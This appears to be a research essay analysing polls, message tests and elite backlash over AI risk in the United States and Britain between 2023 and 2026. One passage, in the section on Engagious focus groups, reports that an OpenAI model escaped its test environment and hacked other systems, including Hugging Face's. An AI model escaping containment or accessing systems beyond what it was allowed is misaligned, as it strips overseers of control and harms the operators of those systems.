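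*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a slide deck from the American firm Blue Rose Research, combines survey experiments on more than 1,000 videos and shows how much each one increased support for Democrats. Populist videos about AI increased it the most. The sample script predicts that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and promises new jobs, health care and housing at the expense of corporations and billionaires.

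ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a critique from a technology policy think tank, calls these slides a Democratic Party messaging document. That is a fair warning about their purpose, but it doesn't show that the measured effects are wrong. Democrats would use the winning videos to compete with Republicans, which is a more serious concern for polarization. People would then associate the message with Democrats, and Republicans who agreed with it at first might turn against it.

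They might not turn against it soon, because AI was still a minor issue for most voters. Blue Rose also uses MaxDiff to rank political issues, and its *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) ranked AI 30th of 40 in importance in March, though it was rising faster than any other issue.

### Echoes and amplifiers

The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that advises campaigners on language, tested messages with a different aim, which was to build support for action on biased AI. Its advice brief, *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), treats the idea that AI might take over as a misconception that distracts people from the problem of bias.

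The FrameWorks Institute used interviews, focus groups and three surveys with a total of 8,255 people. It says the research ran from December 2022 to August 2024 but the surveys ran from July 2022 to March 2023, so at least one of those dates must be wrong. Either way, it published its advice long after it collected the evidence.

Researchers first tried seven metaphors in interviews. They compared AI to an amplifier, steroids, a telescope, a predictable film plot, a credit score, a rigged game and a saw that cuts ever further off course. Later surveys tested amplification again, along with echoes, mining, a rigged system and a machine that shreds data and tapes it back together. The brief recommends only "echo" and "amplification" as metaphors, though it keeps the idea of a rigged system in its advice to talk about who holds power.

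The table compares people who read some of these messages with people who read nothing.

| Message | Belief | Change |
|---|---|---|
| AI amplifies society's biases | AI is unbiased | −4.0% |
| AI amplifies society's biases | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6% (marginal) |
| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8% (not significant) |
| AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |

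These effects are small, and the metaphors may not have caused them. The messages also told people that AI can be biased and cause harm, and the survey then asked whether they believed this. Adding information about power made the echo message more effective, but both versions used the word "echo".

The largest survey compared 14 messages with a control group. If the groups were equal, each had about 225 people, enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.26 standard deviations. The average effect of a metaphor in Brugman and colleagues' meta-analysis was 0.11, so the survey would have missed most real effects, and any it did detect are probably overestimates. The survey also had at least five sets of questions, which makes 70 or more comparisons, and three or four would appear significant by chance. The published graphs cover only the recommended messages, so readers can't check how badly the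 shredder message did.

About 40% of the people surveyed were or leaned Republican, but the Institute reports no results by party. Such results would be useful because Democrats and Republicans might react differently to the many messages that mention harm to "Black, Brown, and low-income communities".

None of the survey messages warned of extinction, so the research can't show how such a warning would have ranked. The brief recommends telling people that AI finds patterns in data and isn't conscious. In focus groups and interviews, this seemed to reassure people who thought AI might take over, though a campaigner worried about extinction would count that as a failure. An AI doesn't need to be conscious to pursue a harmful goal, so the message doesn't address the main argument for the fear. The Institute's *Framing Social Implications of AI Toolkit* (2026) likewise lists "techno-dystopia"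 as an unproductive storyline.

### A warning with an example

Dial tests from the summer of 2026 suggest that the evidence supporting a warning can matter as much as its theme. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. The script began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moved to catastrophic risks and proposals for regulation.

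In the July round, the script backed its claims about catastrophic risks with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the script instead described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. People who might earlier have dismissed warnings of catastrophe as fearmongering now found them plausible.

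This is evidence against the idea that people can't engage with catastrophic risk. It also suggests that the choice of evidence can widen or narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives even when the danger is the same. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by acknowledging that the risk sounds like science fiction. Engagious gives no scores, and people in focus groups influence each other. An A/B test with a large sample could compare the two kinds of evidence properly.

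People may support regulation without being persuaded about catastrophe. In the July round, participants backed six specific measures, including government safety tests and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives remained wary of "more regulation" as a general idea.

In *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, a 2026 LessWrong post, a volunteer canvassing for candidates who favor AI safety reports that voters had become more willing to discuss existential risk over about six months. Voters can be willing to discuss that risk without ranking it above unemployment. But all these tests took place before AI became more salient in September 2026, so the low ranking of extinction may already be out of date.

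## Opinion polls: how far the public is divided about AI risk

In early 2026, most Democrats and most Republicans thought the American government had done too little to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 citizens conducted between 17 February and 20 March. Overall, 65% thought the government had done "too little" and 8% thought it had done too much. The share who answered "too little" was 77% among Democrats, 72% among independents and 53% among Republicans.

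Although both were majorities, they were 24 points apart. Some of the gap probably reflects who was in power, since a Republican who answered "too little" was criticizing her own party's government.

The gap between two parties also has a larger margin of error than the one pollsters usually publish. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) gives a design effect of 1.68, which means that weighting the answers to match the population left 1,330 people about as informative as a simple random sample of 790. If 45% of them belonged to each party, that is about 355 people per party, and the margin on the gap is:

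1.96 × √(0.77 × 0.23/355 + 0.53 × 0.47/355) ≈ 0.07

The true gap was probably between 17 and 31 points. In a poll of this size, a gap of less than about 7 points is hard to distinguish from no gap.

The Center says views on AI regulation are less polarized than views on other subjects. Part of its evidence is a question about whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, but the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were only about ten points larger. Better evidence for the Center's view is that 22% of each party thought Harris and Trump would have done about the same on AI, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration.

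The parties were closer on whether AI is worrying. In June 2025, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, but their concern had fallen by 9 points since 2023 while Democrats' concern had grown. The equal figures may therefore reflect two trends crossing rather than a lasting agreement.

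In an August 2023 YouGov poll summarized in the radio station WIOD's *Poll* (2023), 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed that AI could someday threaten humanity's existence. Nearly three years later, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more*. Clearer Thinking, which studies psychology and decision-making, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI, though conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination.

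Age and experience with AI sometimes divided people more than party did. In a March 2026 NBC News poll, negative ratings of AI exceeded positive ones by 44 points among men aged 18 to 34, while positive ratings led by 2 points among men over 50 (The Washington Times, 2026). YouGov found in April 2023 that 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned that AI might end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them.

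### Why AI had not become a party issue

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked why politicians had done so little with AI as a political issue when it worried so many voters. They ran a preregistered survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024.

Three groups each read a different statement by an invented politician about how automation and AI would affect the economy. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised new jobs and policies to promote the technology. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two. A control group read nothing. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene. They could also choose to sign one of three real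 Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements, or none.

| Statement | Politicians should intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No clear change |

In Battiston and colleagues' study, the optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to sign a petition, while the warning increased demand for intervention without clearly affecting willingness to sign. Their conclusion that politicizing AI reduces people's willingness to act is therefore supported only for the first two statements. Willingness to sign is also a weak measure of action, since only about 3% of participants went on to sign a petition on the website.

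The claim that political statements reduce polarization also needs qualification. The study measured polarization by how often people chose the optimistic or pessimistic petition over the balanced one. Among people willing to sign a petition, the balanced one gained 3.9 points after the optimistic statement and 6.1 points after the balanced statement. The pessimistic statement had no clear effect on polarization by this measure.

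The statements tended to move people away from their earlier views. The optimistic statement reduced worries about jobs only among people who were pessimistic beforehand, while the pessimistic one raised them mostly among optimists. A polarizing message would instead strengthen the views people already held. Perhaps people were easy to sway because they knew little about the subject. Only 24% of the control group knew that language models work by prediction.

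Battiston and colleagues also found no significant difference between the effects on the political left and right. If the two sides were equally large, the comparison between the pessimistic statement and no statement could reliably detect a left-right difference of about 7 points, by the method used earlier for experiments on AI warnings. The result therefore rules out a dramatic split, but the study could have missed a moderate one.

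In a follow-up survey about two months later, the researchers found no remaining effect on policy preferences. They suggest that parties avoided AI because most voters held moderate views and nobody knew who would win or lose from it. But participants had read about jobs, not extinction, and the politician was invented, so they had no familiar leader to follow or oppose. By the autumn of 2026, real politicians were arguing about AI every week.

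### The same question, asked again

Our World in Data notes that few polls on AI have repeated a question in the same words for years. The most useful exception for AI risk is a poll in which YouGov asks how concerned people are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race.

YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans in April 2023 and found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 that November, the share was 43%. YouGov (2025) reported that it fell to 37% in March 2025 and returned to 43% in June. The famous warnings of 2023 and what followed produced no lasting rise in this concern over more than two years.

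The mix of people who were concerned changed, though the averages do not show it. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and September 2026.

| Concerned that AI will end humanity | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 42% | 45% | −3 points |
| September 2026 | 61% | 44% | +17 points |

The gap between liberals and conservatives moved by 20 points, which is issue polarization. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the margin of error on that change would be about 11 points even if each survey included only 330 liberals and 330 conservatives.

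Almost all of the change in concern came from liberals. Conservatives' concern stayed the same, but it should have fallen if warnings about extinction had set off a backlash among them. The figures don't show whether the warnings persuaded liberals but not conservatives, or whether liberals were reacting to something else, such as the Trump administration's friendliness toward AI companies.

It is also uncertain when the gap opened. In early 2026, YouGov asked a slightly different question, about whether "a technology" would end the human race, and 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. That 9-point gap is hard to compare with the later one because the wording differs and the results are split by party rather than ideology. Still, it suggests that some of the division existed before Trump called such fears a "hoax" in September 2026, and that his statement therefore didn't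 cause all of it.

On another repeated question, 53% of Americans said in September 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as little changed from March. People may have become more worried about AI's effect on humanity without changing their minds about the AI they use themselves.

### September and October 2026

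In a poll that YouGov began four days after Trump's "hoax" statement, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans said they put safety before innovation. The results document doesn't name the pollster or the sponsor, so readers can't tell whether someone with a stake in the answer paid for the poll. The result is plausible, though, because other pollsters also found large majorities in favor of caution.

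The same poll can help check whether Republicans were taking their view of AI from Trump. Many had not made up their minds about his AI policy: 40% approved, 18% disapproved and 42% weren't sure. By contrast, 77% approved of his overall performance as president, and almost none were unsure. More Republicans thought Trump prioritized innovation (42%) than safety (28%). Since 73% preferred safety themselves, at least 15% of Republicans must have preferred safety while believing that Trump prioritized innovation.

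This is some evidence against the prediction, from Geoffrey Cohen's research on party cues, that voters will simply adopt their leader's position. But the interviews took place within two days of the "hoax" statement, and many respondents may not have heard it. Someone can also prefer safety and still think talk of extinction is absurd.

Concern remained widespread in the following weeks. In the Quinnipiac poll, published on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) summarizes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new regulations and thought both the administration and Congress were taking the risks too lightly. Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% held that view in an AP-NORC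 poll, and describes the worries as crossing party lines. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

Yet general opinion of AI improved between September and early October. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), by the progressive polling organization Navigator Research, reports that 46% of respondents viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably between 1 and 5 October, compared with 42% and 51% in September. Among Republicans, net favorability (the favorable share minus the unfavorable share) rose from −1 to +15, close to the +17 of December 2025.

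Republicans account for much of this recovery. If they made up 40% of each sample, net favorability among everyone else rose only from about −14 to −8, and the gap between the two groups grew from 13 points to 23 in a month. However, the 16-point rise among Republicans may be partly noise, because with about 400 of them in each survey, the change has a margin of error of about 13 points.

A party cue could explain the rebound, because Trump had recently met the heads of AI companies and argued that the companies should regulate themselves. But 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the executive order he signed around then to rename AI "Super Intelligence". The September drop among Republicans may have been a short-lived reaction to alarming news. People can also view AI favorably and still fear it, as they can with cars or electricity.

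### The danger, the remedy and the leader

How divided Republicans and Democrats look depends on what pollsters ask. Questions about the pace of AI or the choice between safety and innovation produce small gaps, while questions about politicians produce very large ones. Questions about competition with China fall in between. In June 2026, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026).

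In the table, a positive gap means that more Democrats than Republicans gave the answer.

| Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | AI could someday threaten human existence | 75% | 78% | −3 | WIOD |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | +1 | Pew Research Center |
| May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | +5 | YouGov |
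| September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 | YouGov |
| September 2026 | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | +7 | *Trump and AI* |
| February–March 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | +24 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| June 2026 | US lead in AI is extremely or very important | 34% | 54% | −20 | Pew Research Center |
| September 2026 | Approve of Trump's AI policy | 4% | 40% | −36 | *Trump and AI* |

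Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed that AI poses a danger, but by September 2026 they disagreed about how serious it was. 53% of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. The size of that 24-point gap depends partly on which answers we count. If, hypothetically, another 30% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans called the risks somewhat serious, the gap for "at least somewhat serious" would be only 9 points. One poll can therefore support headlines about both division and agreement.

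Republicans seem to support protection from AI more than they support government action. They chose safety almost as often as Democrats did, but far fewer Republicans said the government had done too little. In Engagious' focus groups, conservatives likewise backed specific safety measures but were wary of "more regulation". *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of voters in a Fox News poll in May thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address the issue. A majority that large must include many Republicans.

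Republicans and Democrats are most divided over Trump himself, but less over his AI policy than over his presidency. In the September poll, the gap in approval was 36 points for his AI policy and 73 points for his presidency. Many people also hadn't decided which party to trust on AI. In the NBC News poll in March, 20% said Republicans were better on AI and 19% said Democrats were. On 22 September, the polling firm Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for the Democrats. In October, Navigator Research found that 32% trusted Democrats on AI, 23% trusted Trump and the Republicans, and 44% trusted neither or were unsure. On immigration, only 20% trusted neither or were unsure.

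These three pollsters asked different questions, so the apparent shift toward the Democrats may be smaller than it looks. If it is real, it gives Democratic politicians a reason to talk about AI more, which could weaken Republican support for regulation. Because many respondents are undecided, either party could still claim the issue.

### How the wording changes the answer

In 2025 the polling firm Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split on whether AI had more benefits than drawbacks (42% to 41%), while Pew found five times as many people concerned about AI as excited. Second Raven tried to explain the difference in *What Do People Really Think About AI?* The company put the Ipsos question to 500 American adults, and 50% agreed that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, while 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been thinking about when they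 answered.

Most interviewees had considered only what AI did for individuals, and 62% of them saw more benefits than drawbacks. Among the 36% who had also considered effects on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance, only 31% saw more benefits. So the Ipsos question, which mentions products and services, may lead people to think of a helpful chatbot, while a question about society may lead them to think of unemployment. But the interviews can't prove that thinking about society makes people more negative, because people who already dislike AI may just mention society more often.

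The answer options also affect poll results. Smith (2026) reports in *Poll* that 26% of people in NBC News's March 2026 poll felt positive about AI and 46% felt negative, a net rating of −20, compared with +1 in Navigator Research's October poll. Opinion may have improved between the two polls, but 28% of people in the NBC poll gave neither answer, compared with 9% in Navigator's. When a poll makes it easy to be neutral, people with mild views are not counted as positive or negative.

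Polls about extinction get very different answers depending on whether they ask what AI "could" do or what it "will" do. In the August 2023 poll, at least three-quarters of each party agreed that AI *could someday* threaten human existence. Only four months earlier, 46% had said they were concerned that it *will* end the human race. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% can agree with the first statement without being concerned about the second. The Quinnipiac question, which produced the 73%, asked whether future AI could "potentially threaten human survival", so wording explains part of the gap between that result and YouGov's lower figures.

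People also say fairly readily that something could wipe out humanity. In April 2023, YouGov found that 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to do so, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons and 25% for an alien invasion. These answers are more useful for ranking dangers than for estimating how many people expect to die from any one of them.

Support for slowing AI development depends on which drawbacks the question mentions. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports on a Politico poll published the same month, in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but people were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries. Trump voters were especially likely to want the US to keep its lead.

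Mentioning China doesn't always have this effect. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that managed the risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. That question made caution sound sensible and presented the race as a reason to hurry, while Politico's question presented falling behind as a drawback that people had to accept. A campaigner who quotes either result alone could misjudge how the public would respond to an actual slowdown.

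Forced choices are especially useful to advocates. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, surveyed voters in June 2026 and found that they preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative it offered (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). The result is consistent with the direction of opinion in the other polls. But, as with MaxDiff, the ranking doesn't show how much people care about any of the policies.

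Even a simple question about Trump's handling of AI produced different results. Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) reports 30% approval, *Trump and AI* reports 19% in September, and Navigator Research reports 33% in October. Approval may have fallen and then recovered, but the pollsters also used different samples. Disapproval varied much less (47%, 52% and 52%), so the movement was mostly between approval and uncertainty.

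A poll's wording can affect the gap between Republicans and Democrats as well as the average answer. "Regulation" and "falling behind China" probably mean more to Republicans than to Democrats, so using them in a question can widen or reverse a gap that would barely show in a plain question about danger.

### Left and right in Britain

Evidence from other countries is needed to judge whether AI divides left from right beyond the United States. Perez and Dutta (2025) analyzed the British Social Attitudes survey and found that people with right-wing views saw the benefits of many uses of AI more favorably than people on the left did. They published this in July 2025, when American Democrats and Republicans were still about equally concerned. A left-right difference over AI can therefore exist without Trump, and perhaps comes from older disagreements about business, inequality and government.

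Britons also became more worried about AI in the autumn of 2026. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* links its September survey to a series of warnings that week. The same news reached Britain and the United States, so comparing Labour and Conservative voters over those weeks would help separate the effect of the warnings from that of American party leaders.

### The images people choose themselves

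Unlike these pollsters, who chose the wording themselves, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked people for their own metaphors in *From tools to thieves*. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked about 1,000 Americans in each of 12 months to complete the phrase "AI is like". After they removed invalid answers and those that ChatGPT seemed to have written, 11,790 metaphors remained. They used software to group similar answers, then combined the groups by hand into 20 types.

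| Type of metaphor | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Tool | 10% |
| Brain | 10% |
| Search engine | 9% |
| Assistant | 8% |
| Robot | 8% |
| Mirror | 4% |
| Child | 4% |
| Friend | 2% |
| God | 1% |
| Thief | 0.5% |

Neither the shoggoth nor the parrot was common enough to form a type. The mirror is the most similar to the parrot, because people used it to describe a machine that imitates humans. One participant described AI as a computer that predicts the next word and has no understanding, which is much of what Bender and her colleagues argued using the parrot metaphor. The Terminator appears among the robot metaphors. But the researchers asked for the best metaphor for how AI *works*, so someone who feared AI might still have answered "a calculator".

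The metaphors became more human over time. To measure this, Cheng and colleagues used a language model to compare sentences such as "He is a teacher" and "It is a teacher":

A = log(P(he or she) / P(it))

A metaphor counts as human-like if A is above zero, which means a human pronoun is more likely than "it". The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% in relative terms over the period. People more often compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less often to a computer or a search engine.

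Cheng and colleagues also report that the metaphors became 41% warmer and 8% less competent. They scored each metaphor from −1 to 1 for warmth and for competence, based on how closely its meaning matched words for those traits or their opposites. Percentages are misleading on such a scale, because a rise from 0.05 to 0.07 is a 40% increase but covers only a hundredth of the scale. The direction of the change is more informative than its size. The metaphors became friendlier during the months when warnings of extinction first became prominent.

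The metaphors people choose for AI correlate with how much they trust it. Age, gender, race and use of AI tools explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the type of metaphor and the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised this to 21%. People who called AI a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief tended to trust it less. The model didn't include political party, so it can't show whether Democrats and Republicans picture AI differently. It also doesn't show that metaphors create trust, since a person who already trusts AI has little reason to call it a thief.

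## Backlash to AI warnings from 2023 to 2025

In 2023, the metaphors that ordinary Americans chose for AI were becoming friendlier while experts were publishing their starkest warnings. The strongest reactions to those warnings came from other experts, company heads and government officials. Four episodes between March 2023 and October 2025 show what these critics objected to and how often they objected to the wording.

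### The pause letter and the airstrike article

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its newest model, about two weeks earlier. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't stop quickly.

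The full text, reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), warns of an "out-of-control race" to build "ever more powerful digital minds". It asks whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". But it also asks about propaganda and lost jobs, and most of the measures it proposes are ordinary regulation, such as audits, watermarks, liability for harm and a new agency.

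More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by the first Tuesday night and more than 1,800 by that Friday. Some early signatures were fake. Asia Economy's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* reports that they included those of China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief scientist, Yann LeCun, who opposed the letter.

The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" as evidence of AI's risks. Margaret Mitchell and Emily Bender, who co-wrote the paper, objected, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Mitchell said the letter took questionable ideas for granted and served the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged".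 Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the letter also cited, said AI could worsen the risk of nuclear war or climate disaster without reaching human-level intelligence.

Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, replied that citing researchers meant only that they supported the sentence that cited them, and that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. Citations normally work this way, but a reader who saw the paper in the notes could easily have assumed that its authors supported the campaign.

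Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, sorted the objections to the letter into five groups. Checking which objections a calmer letter would have avoided gives a rough idea of how much the wording mattered.

| Objection | Who made it | Would calmer wording have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| The letter exaggerates what AI can do, and its backers have suspect motives | Bender; the critic Jürgen Geuter | Only the part about exaggeration |
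| A pause does nothing about existing harms | Kapoor and Narayanan | No |
| Companies won't give up this much money | Tim Hwang, head of the data company FiscalNote | No |
| China and Russia won't stop | The investor Daniel Petre; the Center for Data Innovation | No |
| Only governments could enforce a pause, which would set a terrible precedent | The computer scientist Andrew Ng | No |

The letter's critics also disagreed with each other. Bender supported some of its requests and wanted policymakers to look at how technology concentrates power, while Ng thought government intervention was the problem. In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Andrew Sepielli raised the worry that only conscientious developers would heed the letter and careless ones would then take the lead.

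Who signed the letter may also have contributed to the backlash. Musk had signed it, his foundation was a major donor to the Institute, and that July he announced his own AI company, xAI. Not all signatories shared the fears that critics attributed to them. All 37 who gave interviews or answered questionnaires said companies were deploying advanced AI too fast, but many of them neither expected nor wanted a pause, and existential risk wasn't their main concern.

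Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little, so he didn't sign it. On 29 March he argued in TIME magazine that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He compared humanity to a ten-year-old playing chess against a top program, or the 11th century fighting the 21st. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, and said countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

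The next day a Fox News reporter, Peter Doocy, asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the pause letter and then read her Yudkowsky's line about everyone dying. Viewers therefore heard the letter's request and Yudkowsky's prediction as parts of one story. The transcript at The American Presidency Project records laughter in the room, some of it probably at Doocy's delivery, which Jean-Pierre called "quite something".

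Her answer was more serious than the laughter suggests. She responded to the question about extinction by referring to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which is mostly about immediate harms. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* summarizes the blueprint as five principles on matters such as safety, discrimination and privacy.

Some critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign a treaty. In a note added on 31 March, he answered that he meant conventional strikes on data centers, even if a nuclear-armed country threatened to retaliate. The text supports him, since he wrote of running "some risk of nuclear exchange" and never of using nuclear weapons first. However, he also ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, so even readers who understood the proposal could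 be horrified by it.

In April, Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults and estimated that 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed one. Support did not vary by political identity. Democrats were more in favor of regulation by a federal agency, so the parties differed over who should act. In Congress, senators from both parties were calling for oversight.

No major lab announced a pause. When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute claimed more than 30,000 signatures in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) and pointed to congressional hearings, White House meetings and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, saw "not enough action" and said no new laws had passed. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 might have led to hearings even without the letter.

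### The extinction statement and *Nature*

The Center for AI Safety's statement of 30 May 2023 avoided several of these problems. It was one sentence long and did not mention machine minds or call for a moratorium. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 350 people had signed the statement when it was released. The Center verified each name by email or personal contact. In the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the Center said that it could be hard to voice concern about AI's most severe risks and that the statement should "open up discussion". In its press release, the Center also said it was crucial to address the harms people were already experiencing.

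*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay published the day after the statement, asked why it singled out extinction and left out climate change. The essay also argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centers and hand everything over to governments.

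Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that many researchers expected a catastrophe but kept working because they thought others would go on without them. An executive could sincerely believe that too, and so keep building AI while signing a statement that asks governments to restrain everyone at once. This explanation is convenient for executives, though, and outsiders can't easily tell a sincere signer from one who signed for publicity.

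Comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war seems to have led people to rank the dangers. When pollsters showed Americans the statement, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. In a follow-up survey, people who disagreed explained why in their own words.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% |
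| Humans will stay in control of AI | 9% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |

Many of those who mentioned other priorities named nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. A person who thinks AI is less urgent than nuclear war might still support action on AI, so the comparison may have reduced agreement with the statement. But people don't always know their own reasons, and some could have thought of this objection after they had already rejected the statement.

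Adding climate change to the list might have pleased some of these critics, but it could also have made the statement look like a Democratic one. In Rethink Priorities' April poll, Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to name climate change as the most likely cause of human extinction.

The best-known objection was an editorial in the journal *Nature* that June. AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* reproduces its two main points. The first is that the image of an all-powerful machine pushes countries to compete for AI, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. The second is that this image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. The editorial concluded that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk weren't constructive.

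An August opinion article in Scientific American accused "AI doomers" of relying on "junk science" from AI companies to support a fantasy of machines going rogue.

In July, Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, called *Nature*'s dismissal irresponsible and urged it to reconsider. Huw Price, a philosopher who had signed the pause letter, expanded the reply into an article, Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*. His argument is about how sure we need to be before we ignore a danger. Suppose a precaution costs C, the disaster would cost L, and the precaution would prevent it. In expectation, the precaution is worth taking if the probability of disaster, p, satisfies:

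p × L > C, or p > C/L

A precaution worth taking against one loss is also worth taking against a loss a million times larger but a million times less likely. Price draws a comparison with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers' warnings about its seals. NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk nearer 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a crude upper limit for the acceptable risk from an AI that could kill everyone.

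An expert who says we should keep the danger in mind therefore needs only a modest probability that it is real, whereas an equally qualified expert who says we should stop talking about it has to be almost certain that it isn't. Price also answers the objection that this reasoning would forbid nearly anything if someone imagined a large enough disaster, saying that the probabilities AI researchers give are nowhere near tiny.

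This is a strong reply to anyone who dismisses the risk, but a weaker one to *Nature*'s two main points, which concern the effects of talking about extinction. Such talk can start an arms race even if the danger is real. *Nature* warned that competition over military AI raises the risk of catastrophic conflict. If doomsday talk makes a war between nuclear powers even slightly more likely, then by Price's own principle that possibility also deserves attention. Neither side offered evidence of how large this effect is.

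Like Price, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that people can discuss both kinds of harm. By then the dispute had become partly about measurable facts.

### What happened to attention after the statement

If warnings of extinction distract people from AI's immediate harms, online searches, funding and policy should have shifted away from those harms after the spring of 2023. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that the warnings distracted individual readers, but couldn't test whether they distracted institutions.

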